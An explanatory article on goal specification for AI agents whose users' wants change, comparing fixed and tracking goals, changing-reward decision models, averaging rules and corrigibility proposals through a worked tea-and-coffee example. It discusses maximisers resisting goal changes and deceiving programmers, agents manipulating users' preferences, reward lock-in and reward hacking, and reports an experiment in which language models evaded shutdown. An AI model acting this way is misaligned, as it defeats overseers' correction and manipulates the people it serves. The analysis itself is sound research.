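# Specifying agent goals that follow a person's changing desires

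## Fixed goals, tracking goals and a two-day example

Goal specification is the part of the theory of artificial agents that deals with how to state what an agent should pursue. The obvious goal for an agent that works for a person is to pursue what that person wants. But people change their minds, and this can be partly because of what the agent does. A designer can therefore write the goal in two ways. The designer can record what the person wants at the time of writing and have the agent pursue that from then on, or write a goal that refers to whatever the person turns out to want, so that the agent's task changes when the person's wants do.

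The second way seems natural for an assistant, but it creates planning problems. The agent may achieve its goal better by persuading the person to want something easier to supply. It may fail to prepare for a foreseeable change of mind, or stop asking her what she wants once it thinks it can predict the answer. If it also has its own preferences about how things should be, her new wants may conflict with them. Proposals for dealing with these problems come mostly from decision theory and AI safety research. "Want" here means what the person would choose or ask for at a given time. "Desire" and "preference" mean the same unless a source distinguishes them.

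### States, actions and expected value

Most of the proposals share a formal setting, the Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, which describes everything that affects what happens next. For a household assistant, the state includes what is in the cupboard, what day it is and what the person has asked for. The agent takes an action, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action. A reward function R assigns a number to each step. For an agent that serves a person, R represents how that person, in a given state of mind, judges the step. A policy specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet, including situations that never occur.

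Since chance plays a part, one policy can lead to many different courses of events. To get its expected value, multiply the total reward of each course of events by the probability of that course under the policy, and add up the results. A gamble that brings 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of 3. The standard task, in the form that Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, set down before they alter it, is to find the policy π with the highest expected sum of rewards over H steps:

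E_π [ R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … ], with H terms in the sum,

where s₀ is the first state, a₀ the first action, s₁ the state that follows, and so on. An agent that chooses its policy in this way is a maximiser. Some authors replace the reward function with a utility function U, which gives one number to the whole course of events, and speak of maximising expected utility.

A maximiser will accept a worse first step if later steps more than make up for it, so its plans can involve the person's future wants. The formula also has only one R, which does not depend on the date. If the person judges a step one way on Monday and another way on Friday, somebody has to decide which judgement R records.

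### Two readings of "what she wants"

The phrase "do what she wants" has two readings, which philosophers call *de re* and *de dicto*. On the *de re* reading, the agent should pursue the particular thing she wants, such as tea. On the *de dicto* reading, it should pursue whatever fits the description "what she wants". Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, defined an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, and chose the *de dicto* reading. In his example, the AI goes out to buy apples because it believes the operator likes them, but she prefers oranges. Christiano still calls the AI aligned, because it is trying to do what she wants even though it is mistaken about her tastes. On his account, the AI would also try to do what she wants when deciding whether to ask her a question, weighing how much the choice matters to her and how unsure it is against how annoying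 the question would be.

His example concerns a mistake, and the operator's taste stays the same throughout. If her wants change over time, the two readings differ even for an agent that makes no mistakes. A fixed goal is a permanent copy of the person's wants at one moment. A tracking goal refers to her wants, so what the agent must pursue changes when they change. If she switches from tea to coffee, an agent with a fixed goal copied beforehand must still pursue tea, even if it knows she no longer likes it. An agent with a tracking goal must now pursue coffee. In one sense its goal hasn't changed, since "serve whatever she wants" reads the same before and after.

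The line between fixed and tracking goals is blurred because people have desires about their own later desires. Someone who prefers tea today may also want tomorrow's request honoured, even if it is for something else. An agent whose fixed goal includes both desires will switch to coffee when she does. It will act differently from an agent with a tracking goal only if she later drops the second desire too, for example by telling the agent to ignore what she asks for late at night. A tracking goal also needs further specification, because "what she wants" may mean what she wants when the agent acts, when she receives the result, or when she looks back on it, and these can conflict. Christiano called the phrase more problematic than "trying", and counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

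### Which kind is better, and which is likelier

The two kinds of goal are also called static alignment and dynamic alignment. Arguably, developers have more reason to want the dynamic kind but are more likely to end up with the static one.

A system with a fixed goal goes out of date as people's desires change. A person may give up the task she set, or keep the same words but mean something else by them, as when someone who has always wanted to avoid harm starts to count harm to animals. Over longer periods, a widely used system with today's moral views built in would impose them on later generations, who had no say in the original goal and might have reached better views. This argument relies on the idea that morals improve with time, and there are counterexamples in recent history. The weaker claim that later people should make up their own minds doesn't depend on that idea.

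Tracking has drawbacks that a fixed goal avoids or reduces. The agent has to keep watching the person to find out what she wants, and someone who can feed it false signals can steer it. It also has to choose between wants that conflict at a single moment, such as a woman's New Year resolution to exercise for half an hour a day and her wish, at half past eleven one January night, only to go to bed. For some tasks, a goal that resists change looks like an advantage. If a system's job is to warn people away from a nuclear waste store for centuries, most of those who try to alter its message may have bad reasons.

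Both kinds of agent can have a reason to influence what the person wants. An agent with a fixed goal gains if she keeps her original wants, because she will then help it rather than get in its way. An agent with a tracking goal gains if she comes to want things that are easy to provide. A strong maximiser with a tracking goal would steer her to the easiest want, which is as narrow a target as her original wants. This weakens the argument that a tracking goal is the lesser danger because it leaves her more room, since many different wants may be easy to satisfy and only one set is the original.

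The argument about likelihood is based on how each goal is trained. To instil a fixed goal, a trainer rewards actions that satisfy one unchanging set of wants. To instil a tracking goal, she has to reward the agent for satisfying whatever the person wants at the time, and withhold the reward when it satisfies a want the person has dropped. The training data must therefore include wants that change, from A to B and later to C, or the agent will never learn to follow the person's current wants. If real data contains too few such changes, the trainer has to simulate them. Once in use, a tracking agent must also notice when the person's wants have changed, which takes a better understanding of its own situation than a fixed goal strictly requires. Developers who fear that such understanding makes deception easier may try to limit it. Testing will not readily reveal which goal the agent has learned,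 because agents with either goal behave alike until the person's wants change. The tester therefore has to feign a change and make the agent believe it.

These arguments about training are not backed by measurements, and the last step, from "simpler" to "likelier", is open to doubt. A system trained on requests from many people who want different things cannot do well by copying any one set of wants, so it has to respond to the request it is given. That would push it somewhat towards tracking, though a system can follow the latest request without planning for the next one.

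### Corrigibility, and why a maximiser keeps its goal

A further claim for tracking goals is that they make an agent easier to correct. The usual word is "corrigible", which Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, introduced for an agent that tolerates or assists outside correction. They ask for at least four things:

1. The agent tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
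2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button if they break, or at least reports the breakage.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds other systems.

The main definition in Arbital's *Corrigibility*, an encyclopedia entry on the same idea, is weaker on one point. It requires only that the agent be under no pressure to interfere. The entry treats active help as a stronger version that designers might not want, since they may prefer an agent that stays passive about its own shutdown.

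The list is demanding because an ordinary maximiser has a reason to violate it. Suppose that an agent maximises U, and that its programmers want it to maximise a different function, U\*. If they make the change, the agent will follow the policy that is best by U\*. If they do not, it will follow the policy that is best by U. The agent judges both futures by U, so the second policy cannot come out worse. If it comes out better by some amount d, the agent will accept any loss smaller than d, as measured by U, to stop the change. Arbital gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. Altering it to collect bottle caps would lead to fewer stamps, so by its present preferences the alteration is a loss. The agent has the same reason to resist even if it understands that its programmers meant to give it U\* all along, and Soares and colleagues point out that this knowledge gives it a motive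 to deceive them.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved a result of this kind for agents that can rewrite themselves. If an agent modifies itself only when doing so strictly increases value as measured by its current utility function, it will not change that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, built a model in which each action affects the environment and also determines the agent's utility function at the next step. If the agent in this model scores later states by its current utility function, it protects that function. If it scores each later state by whatever function it will have by then, it does best to give itself a function that is easy to satisfy.

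Some philosophers doubt that rationality alone requires an agent to keep its goals. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler argue that an agent that drops a goal never fails to take the means to a goal it has, because by the time the failure comes it no longer has that goal. A critic in the online discussion of their paper replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose the desire to finish it. The critic says that when Marian decides not to press the button, she still wants the wall blue and is choosing something that will prevent it, which is as clear a failure to take the means as there could be. The dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. But if an agent's designers have written a formula that scores all later states by the present U,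 the agent will protect U whether or not rationality requires it to.

The conclusion depends on the assumption that a change of goal affects only the agent's later choices. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes an agent whose one aim is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible, but pressing the left button gives it the aim of pressing the right one. The agent can't serve its original goal at all without accepting a new one. When Gallow draws an agent's desires at random and asks what they would make it rational to do, he finds a bias towards keeping those desires, but no guarantee that keeping them is rational. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point about the claim that agents will avoid being shut down. An agent may have many final goals, including respect for human preferences, and survival can serve one of them without serving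 the whole set.

Thorstad also looks at how real systems behave. In the most thorough test he found, Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of mathematics problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. A prompt that told them to comply reduced this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later tried three leading models and found that the resistance vanished when the instructions explained how to let the shutdown happen. The experiment provides little evidence about the argument above, because its models were trying to finish a task under unclear orders and nobody proposed to change their goals.

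A tracking goal removes part of the maximiser's reason to resist. When the person asks for something new, the agent's goal stays the same, and the agent learns from her request what that goal now requires. If she wants it switched off, the goal requires it to switch off. But the rule the agent uses to work out what she wants is fixed, so the argument about U and U\* applies fully to that rule. Soares and colleagues imagine designers who tell an agent to maximise the inner satisfaction of all human beings, and who expect that if it does something alarming they need only express their dissatisfaction. The agent would investigate whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it would still resist being turned off. One response, the indifference method, adjusts the agent's utility so that it neither gains nor loses from a change of goal.

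### The two-day example

The proposals use different formulas, and their toy problems are hard to compare. The problem below was invented for this comparison and is small enough to solve by hand under every proposal.

On day 1 Ana wants tea. Left alone, she will still want tea on day 2 with probability 0.7, and will want coffee with probability 0.3. There is tea in the house. There is no coffee, and the agent can buy it only on day 1, at a cost of 1. On day 1 the agent can also try to influence her, again at a cost of 1. It can persuade her to want coffee on day 2, or persuade her to stay with tea, and whichever it tries works for certain. On day 2 it sees what she wants and serves one cup. How much the cup is worth depends on her state of mind:

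| Ana's state of mind | Value of a cup of tea | Value of a cup of coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting tea | 6 | 0 |
| Wanting coffee | 0 | 10 |

The rows of the table are two reward functions, one for each state of mind, and the costs count the same in both. The table also assumes that a 10 from one state of mind and a 6 from the other are on the same scale. Several of the proposals need this assumption, though it is not obvious what it means for coffee to please Ana more in one state of mind than tea pleases her in the other.

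The agent has eleven policies. If it buys no coffee, it can only serve tea, but it can leave her alone or persuade her in either direction, which gives three policies. If it buys coffee and leaves her alone, it has four possible rules for day 2: serve what she wants, serve the opposite, always serve tea, or always serve coffee. If it buys coffee and persuades her, it knows what she will want and only has to choose which drink to serve, which gives two policies for each direction of persuasion.

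Most readers would probably want the agent to buy the coffee, leave Ana's wants alone, and serve what she asks for. If the agent does not influence her and each cup is scored by what she wants when she gets it, the expected value without coffee in the house is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 0 = 4.2. If the agent buys coffee and serves what she asks for, the expected value is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 − 1 = 6.2. The coffee is therefore worth buying even though it will probably go unused.

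The case against persuasion is that whether Ana switches to coffee is her own decision, and she hasn't asked for help making it. This argument doesn't come from the arithmetic, and someone who thought the coffee was bad for her might disagree with it.

The test for each specification in the following sections is whether an agent that maximises it will adopt this plan. An agent can depart from the plan by not buying the coffee, by trying to make Ana want coffee more or less, or by serving her a cup she no longer wants.

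## Judging by past, present, later or averaged wants

Ana values the same cup differently in her two states of mind, but a maximiser needs one number for each course of events. To get that number, the designer must choose whether to use Ana's judgement on day 1, her judgement when she drinks the cup, her judgement when she looks back, or a mixture. Carroll and colleagues built a formal model in which each choice becomes a different formula. Philosophers have studied the same choice for people who decide about their own future, and one of their answers, averaging, has since been proposed as a way to make AI systems easier to correct.

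### A decision process in which rewards change

The model is the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts:

- S is the set of states the world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state θ covers everything that affects how she evaluates what happens, so it includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the agent.
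- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that the world moves to state sₜ₊₁ and the person to cognitive state θₜ₊₁, given where both were at time t and what the agent did.
- R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ) is the reward for a step as someone in cognitive state θ judges it. There is one such reward function for each θ.

The model differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in how it treats θ. Because θ appears in T, the agent's action can change what the person wants as well as the world. R also depends on θ, so the same step can have several rewards, and nothing in the model determines which one counts. In the two-day example, Θ has two members, wanting tea and wanting coffee, and persuasion works by changing the probabilities in T.

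Carroll and colleagues argue that a designer still has to decide whose judgement counts if she tries to recover an ordinary decision process by treating the person's cognitive state as one more feature of the world. She has to write one reward for each enlarged state. If she scores every step by the person's cognitive state at that step, she has already chosen to judge by present wants.

The choice of which desires to judge by does no harm when the same policy is best by all of them. Carroll and colleagues call a policy optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total when R(…; θ) scores every step, including steps at which the person is in some other cognitive state. A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every θ the person could reach. Ana's problem is ambiguous in this sense. If a desire for tea scores every step, the best policy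 is to leave her alone, buy nothing and serve tea, which scores 6. If a desire for coffee scores every step, it is to leave her alone, buy coffee and always serve it, which scores 9.

In their own example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories. At each step the system either influences him, which puts him in an influenced cognitive state where he is a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Each act of influence is worth −100 by his natural judgement and +100 by his influenced judgement. If doing nothing counts as 0, then by his natural judgement the system should never influence him, even if he has already become a conspiracy theorist. By his influenced judgement it should always influence him, even if he has stopped being one.

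Most people will side with the natural Bob, but nothing in the numbers justifies that choice. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can look desirable in a different story with the same mathematical structure. A child who hates violin practice until she has done some, and then loves it, could have the same two reward functions as Bob. A designer therefore can't always determine the right objective from the model alone, and needs a view about which changes of mind are legitimate.

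### Scoring by the wants of the moment, the end or the start

In this setting, an objective scores a whole course of events. Three of the objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare differ only in which cognitive state goes into the reward function. Each one sums the reward over the steps t = 0 to H − 1.

| Objective | Score of a course of events | Who judges each step |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ) | The person as she is at that step |
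| Final | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ_H) | The person as she is at the end |
| Initial | Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θ₀) | The person as she was at the start |

The real-time objective is attractive because the person who lives through a moment seems the right one to judge it. Recommender systems that learn to maximise clicks over a long period come close to this objective, since each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. In Bob's case, the objective gives −100 for the first act of influence, because he is still in his natural state, and +100 for every later one. These rewards cancel out over two steps but total 100 over three, while leaving him alone would give 0. So with any horizon longer than two steps, the agent makes Bob a conspiracy theorist and keeps him one, although he objects at the start.

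Carroll and colleagues say that an objective creates an incentive for influence when every policy that is best under it changes how the person's wants develop, compared with an agent that always does nothing. They prove that the real-time objective creates such incentives in a simple class of problems, where the person has two possible cognitive states and a particular action moves her permanently from the first to the second. If some policy earns a higher average reward per step after the move than any policy earns without it, and the horizon is long enough, then every best policy makes the move. This is because the gains from later steps add up and eventually exceed the limited reward the agent loses while changing her.

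The final objective lets the person judge everything in retrospect, on the theory that people judge better with hindsight. It gives an agent even more freedom to influence her. In Bob's case, the agent benefits from influencing him even if it plans only one step ahead, because he judges that step after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues think this objective resembles the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people compare finished answers. A model can do well in those comparisons by flattering the judges or hiding information from them.

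A related problem arises for nudges, which steer people's choices without forcing them. Pettigrew explains in *Nudging for changing selves* that Paul and Sunstein objected to judging a nudge by whether the person nudged approves of it. If a nudge leads someone into a decision that changes her values, she may approve of the nudge afterwards only because her values changed.

The initial objective amounts to a fixed goal. The agent gets no credit for satisfying new wants, so it seems to have no reason to create them. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the agent copies his wants, the best policy is to keep him one. If he then returns by chance to his natural state and would rather be left alone, the agent influences him again, because his present objection doesn't affect the score. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. A therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a user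 with unhealthy habits of thought could also lock him in, by encouraging habits he would otherwise have come to question. Copying the person's wants again from time to time may not help, since someone the agent has locked in may ask for more of the same.

Serving a person's initial wants can also turn the person against them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even though the life wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. An agent with the initial objective gets him to take up poetry, and his reward function then changes to one that opposes being a poet. The agent keeps encouraging him, although he now values each further step at −10. Nothing in the model limits how negative that value can be, so the outcome can be arbitrarily bad by the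 wants he has at the time.

Carroll and colleagues examine three other objectives. The first judges the agent by the wants the person would have had without it. The second forbids any departure from those wants. The third allows the agent to influence her wants as long as every reward function she could come to have rates its policy at least as highly as doing nothing.

### Averaging over a person's selves

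Each of the three objectives uses one judge for a given step. A designer could instead average how the person's present and future selves judge the outcome. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) worked out such a rule for people facing decisions that may change what they value, such as choosing a career or becoming a parent. He models the problem on group choice, and in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, a blog post about the book, he describes himself as a corporate entity made up of selves with different values.

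Pettigrew first considers a view he calls the Unchanging Utility Solution, which is close to the real-time objective. It adds up how good each moment is for the self who exists then. He thinks this is right for matters of taste. His brother, who hated broccoli, refused to learn to like it because he would then end up eating it. The joke works because the later self would enjoy the broccoli.

For other values, Pettigrew gives two counterexamples. Chinara is thinking of writing a novel. While she is working on it, she will care a great deal about having written one, but she sees little value in a half-finished book, and once she has finished she will no longer care much. She never gets something at the time she values it, so the view counts against writing the book. Pettigrew thinks writing it must at least be rational. Aneri is choosing between conservation work, which suits her present values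 fairly well, and the police, where she would come to value conformity and the job would then suit her slightly better than conservation work would. The view requires her to join the police, however much her values would have to change. Pettigrew replies that someone who would accept any change of values in order to be better satisfied afterwards hardly seems to hold her present values at all.

His own rule starts from a state s, which specifies both what happens and what the person values at each time. If her selves at times 1 to n assign the outcome utilities U₁(s) to Uₙ(s), the utility she should use in deciding is

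U_G(s) = α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s),

where the weights α₁ to αₙ are at least zero, add up to 1, and may differ from state to state. The value of an option a is the expected value of this average:

V_G(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U_G(s), summed over all states s.

The probability P is the one the person holds now. Pettigrew sees no need to average beliefs, because a rational person's present beliefs already reflect what she knows about her beliefs at other times. But her present values don't reflect her other values in this way. Similarly, a member of a group could accept a decision based on the leader's well-informed beliefs but object to one based on the leader's tastes.

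Under this rule, each self judges the whole outcome, including the parts that other selves will live through. Chinara's present wish for a finished book therefore counts, even though she will no longer have that wish when the book is finished. Pettigrew acknowledges that the rule can give different results when the same options are described in more or less detail. His remedy is to describe outcomes so fully that no further detail would change the value that any past, present or possible future self puts on them.

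The rule also needs the utilities of different selves to be on one scale. Suppose a diner must choose between two menus. The first begins with a pill that makes him love both lemon sorbet and chocolate ice cream, but the ice cream more, and then offers the sorbet. The second begins with a pill that makes him hate both, but the ice cream slightly less, and then offers the ice cream. Whichever menu he picks, he will end up preferring the ice cream. Pettigrew thinks the diner should obviously take the first menu, because he will love what he gets, and averaging gives the same answer. But this argument compares how much one possible self likes sorbet with how much another dislikes ice cream. An agent that could observe only the order of the diner's preferences could not make that comparison.

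### Which selves get more weight

Equal weights are the simplest choice, but Pettigrew rejects them because of what he calls the Stoic objection. People's values tend to adapt to their surroundings, and he cites research suggesting that police training has this effect. A person can therefore choose her later values by choosing her surroundings. Suppose an activist could make her society less oppressive. Her past, present and future selves would each value the reformed society at 4. She could instead leave society as it is and come to accept it. Her past and present selves value that outcome at 2, and her adapted future self values it at k. If the three selves have equal weight, she ought to adapt whenever k is more than 8. Pettigrew finds this intolerable, and he sees something wrong even in milder cases, where people would say that she had sold out.

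He therefore gives a self more weight the closer its utilities are to the current self's, counting only outcomes that the decision could produce. The idea draws on another of Parfit's cases, in which a young Russian nobleman signs over to the peasants the estates he will inherit and gets his wife to promise never to let him undo it. In middle age he asks her to undo it. Parfit thinks she should refuse because, in an important sense, the older man is not the person she made the promise to. Pettigrew infers that how closely two selves are connected depends partly on how similar their values are.

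Weights of this kind can reverse the result for Aneri. Suppose her past and present selves value a police career at 2, her future self as an officer would value it at 18, and all her selves in the conservation job would value that job at 6. With equal weights, the police career averages about 7.3 and the conservation job 6. The conservation job comes out ahead if the future officer's weight is below a quarter.

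Weights that depend on the current self can shift over time, and Pettigrew shows that someone whose weights shift can accept a series of trades that leaves her worse off. Suppose she is due one block of chocolate on each of two days. At first both days count equally, so she swaps her blocks for 0.6 on the first day and 1.5 on the second, a gain of 0.1 in total. Later the second day counts for only 0.4 as much as the first. Her holding is now worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2, so she swaps it for 0.96 and 0.7, worth 1.24. She ends up with less chocolate on each day than she began with. Pettigrew denies that this makes her irrational, and argues that permanently equal weights would alienate her from her own decisions. An assistant whose weights favour the person's current wants has a more practical problem, since it may abandon preparations halfway when those wants change, after it has paid for them.

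Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, doubts that the theory gives much guidance. On Pettigrew's account, rationality requires only that the weights add up to 1, so almost any decision can count as the best for some choice of weights. Burri takes up his example of Fernando, who can commit part of his pension to charity now, knowing that in retirement he will want the money for himself. Giving more weight to selves closer to his present one favours committing it, which seems right. In Burri's reversed case, Fernanda now wants to spend the money on quirky portraits and knows that she will later prefer charity, and the same argument favours committing it to the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give more weight to the later Fernanda because her values are morally better. Pettigrew's theory can accommodate this, but only by setting the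 weights to match a moral judgement that has already settled the decision.

The objection also applies to an agent that averages someone else's wants over time. Fernando has the authority to set the weights himself because all the selves are his, but an assistant must get them from its designer or from the person it serves. If it asks her, her present self decides how much her later selves count.

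### An AI that averages over its own goals

Goldstein, a philosopher, has proposed the rule as a way to build corrigible AI. He applies it to the AI's own current and possible future utility functions, rather than those of the person it serves. When people change their minds about what the AI should do, they offer it a new utility function, and the AI decides whether to accept it.

In his example, an AI has made 500 paperclips and values each at 1. If it keeps its goal, it will make 500 more. If it switches to staples, it will make 500 of them, and its new utility function will value each at 10. The utilities are as follows:

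| Choice | Present AI | Future AI with the paperclip goal | Future AI with the staple goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1000 | 1000 | 0 |
| Switch to the staple goal | 500 | 500 | 5000 |

An ordinary maximiser uses the first column, compares 1000 with 500, and keeps its goal. An averaging AI scores each choice by averaging the values given by its present utility function and the one it will have if it makes that choice. Keeping the goal gives (1000 + 1000) / 2 = 1000. Switching gives (500 + 5000) / 2 = 2750, so the AI accepts the change. If each choice has only a 90% chance of producing the intended goal, the values are 925 and 2525, and the AI still accepts.

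Goldstein names two conditions for this to work generally. The AI must trust its developers to install the goal they promise, and they must "sweeten" the offer, so that the new goal assigns more utility than the old one to results that take about as much effort. In his example, if each staple were worth 1, as each paperclip is, switching would have a value of 500 and the AI would refuse. It accepts only if a staple is worth more than 3. Such an AI is corrigible only when the correction is sweetened, so developers who discovered a dangerous mistake would still have to offer it more utility than the goal they wanted to remove. Goldstein suggests starting AIs with dull utility functions to leave room for better offers.

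Sweetening also creates the main danger. If the AI gains from having a goal that is easy to score highly on, it need not wait for an offer. It could rewrite its utility function so that each paperclip counts for 10, or manipulate the developers into doing so if only they can. Goldstein calls this reward hacking, and Pettigrew found the same fault in equal weights.

His first remedy is a penalty on sweetened goals. Following Pettigrew, he lowers the weight of a future utility function as it becomes more extreme. He then borrows an idea from the indifference method to set the weight exactly. Let λ be the weight on the present utility function and X the value that the new one assigns to 500 staples. The AI is indifferent between keeping its goal and switching when

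λ × 500 + (1 − λ) × X = 1000, which gives λ = (X − 1000) / (X − 500).

Raising the value of a staple from 10 to 100 raises X from 5000 to 50,000 and λ from about 0.89 to about 0.99. The new goal therefore gets less weight now if the AI would gain more from it later.

This removes the gain from a large increase, but Goldstein also hopes that it will leave the AI willing to adopt a modest new goal, such as one that values each staple at 1. His formula doesn't give this result. With X at 500, switching is worth 500 whatever λ is, and keeping the goal is worth 1000, so the AI refuses. With X above 1000, the penalty makes the AI indifferent, so it has no reason to manipulate the developers or to cooperate with them.

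The second remedy penalises effort. Let E(a) be the effort that an action takes, such as the computation it uses. If E(a) is below a threshold, the AI judges the action by the average of its present and future utility functions. Otherwise it uses its present utility function alone. Accepting an offered goal takes little effort, so the AI includes that goal in the average. Manipulating the developers takes a lot, so the AI ignores a goal it could get only that way. By making some changes easy and others hard, people then control which ones the AI will pursue. Goldstein measures the effort of actions instead of outcomes because an AI might otherwise get a new goal as a by-product of something else and attribute the effort to that other outcome.

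Goldstein raises several of the difficulties with this in his own draft. An AI that can rewrite itself easily escapes the penalty. A long manipulation may consist of small steps that each stay under the threshold, and Goldstein would address this with a threshold for whole series of actions. The AI might also manipulate constantly at a low level, through innocent-looking acts that take little effort and slightly raise the chance of a more rewarding goal. He relies on the first penalty to make these acts not worth even that small effort. The effort penalty still depends on weights that somebody has to calculate for each new goal.

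One reader who commented on the draft asked how a designer would measure effort. Goldstein suggested counting computation or counting the basic actions that make up a larger one, and called both ideas sketchy. The same reader disputed his claim that averaging is more general than the indifference method, since later versions of that method allow repeated changes of goal. Another reader asked whether the proposed agent is simply an ordinary maximiser with a more complicated utility function, and Goldstein agreed that one can see it that way. This matters for corrigibility because the agent will use the averaging rule to evaluate any attempt by the developers to replace that rule, so it has the same reason to resist as any other maximiser has when someone tries to change its utility function.

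### The two-day verdicts

Ana's example applies these objectives to the same decision. Seven of the eleven policies don't come out best in any column below, so only the other four matter. The averages give equal weight to what Ana wants on day 1 and what she wants on day 2.

| Policy | Real-time | Initial | Equal average | Equal average if coffee is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave her alone, buy nothing, serve tea | 4.2 | **6** | **5.1** | 5.1 |
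| Leave her alone, buy coffee, serve what she wants | 6.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| Persuade her to want coffee, buy it, serve it | **8** | −2 | 3 | **8** |
| Persuade her to stay with tea, buy nothing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Under the real-time objective, the agent persuades Ana to want coffee, for a score of 10 − 2 = 8. It would still do so if persuasion took up to 2.8 points off the score. The final objective gives the same scores, because the only cup is the one she drinks on the last day. The agent's motive to persuade her does not depend on her liking coffee more than tea. If each were worth 6 to her when she wanted it, buying coffee and serving what she asked for would score 5, and so would persuading her to stay with tea. If persuasion took slightly less off the score, the agent would keep her on tea to avoid buying coffee.

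An agent with the initial objective leaves her alone, buys nothing and serves tea no matter what she asks for. It has no reason to persuade her to stay with tea, since a cup is worth 6 by her day-1 wants even if she no longer likes it. But this assumes she drinks it. If she pours away a cup she doesn't want, that cup is worth nothing, and the agent persuades her to stay with tea because that scores 5, while leaving her alone scores 0.7 × 6 = 4.2.

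Equal averaging falls between the two. If Ana switches to coffee and gets it, her day-1 self values the cup at 0 and her day-2 self at 10, so the average is 5. If she gets tea, the average is 3. Buying coffee therefore gains 2 with probability 0.3, an expected gain of 0.6, which is less than its cost of 1, so the agent buys nothing. If coffee is worth 20 to her when she wants it, buying it is worthwhile, but persuading her to switch is better still. The agent follows the intended plan only if coffee is worth between about 12.7 and 14.9.

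Changing the weights doesn't remove this difficulty. With coffee back at 10, let w be the weight on her day-2 wants. If w is below about 0.56, the agent buys nothing and leaves her alone. Between 0.56 and 0.6, it persuades her to stay with tea. Between 0.6 and about 0.74, it buys the coffee and serves what she asks for, and above that it persuades her to want coffee. Using Goldstein's indifference condition to make doing nothing and persuading her to want coffee equally good gives a weight of about 0.68, which happens to fall in the right range. But to calculate that weight, the designer needs to know how likely Ana is to change her mind, how much she will enjoy the coffee and what persuasion costs.

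Pettigrew's weighting by closeness gives day-2 Ana the same weight whether she came to want coffee by herself or the agent talked her into it, because her wants are equally close to those of day-1 Ana either way. The objection to persuading her depends on how she came to want coffee, which the average doesn't include. Goldstein's effort penalty could separate the two cases if persuasion took more effort than shopping. With coffee worth 20, the agent would then judge persuasion by Ana's day-1 wants alone, and it would buy the coffee without persuading her. But in the example, persuading her and buying coffee each take 1 unit of effort, so a threshold based on effort would treat them alike.

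## Removing the agent's reasons to shape what the person wants

Ana may acquire a taste for coffee by herself, or the agent may talk her into it. To tell which happened, a designer has to compare how her wants develop with how they would have developed without the agent. Several objectives use this comparison. A simpler idea is to limit how far ahead the agent plans, so that it never benefits from influencing her.

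### Influence compared with doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues assume that the agent can always do nothing. Write π₀ for the policy that does nothing at every step. Under π₀ the person goes through some sequence of cognitive states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, and each possible sequence has a probability. This distribution is the natural evolution of her wants. A policy π influences her if it changes the distribution:

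P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀).

An objective gives the agent an incentive to influence the person when all the best policies under that objective influence her. If even one of them lets her desires change naturally, the agent can do equally well without influencing her.

In Ana's case, only persuasion counts as influence, because it changes the probabilities of what she will want on day 2 and buying coffee does not. In real life, seeing a packet of coffee on the kitchen counter might make her want some. Buying it would then count as influence too, even if the agent only meant to have it ready.

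Carroll and colleagues define an influence incentive without reference to the agent's reasons. They give the example of an objective that rewards an agent only for acting as randomly as possible. The best policy doesn't depend on the person at all, but if random actions change her wants, the objective still creates an influence incentive. They chose this broad definition because influence can harm a person whether it is planned or a side effect.

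### How far ahead the agent plans

Influencing a person often lowers the agent's reward at first and raises it later, so one remedy is to stop the agent from planning far ahead. Carroll and colleagues found conflicting advice in earlier work. Some researchers recommended short planning horizons, while others proposed longer ones as a cure or described influence by agents that plan only one step ahead. The conflict arises because the horizon H affects influence in three ways.

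The length of an agent's training episodes limits the ways it can influence a person. If changing someone's mind takes N steps, an agent trained on episodes shorter than N can't do it within an episode, so it can't learn that doing so increases its reward. Longer episodes make new kinds of influence possible and rule out none.

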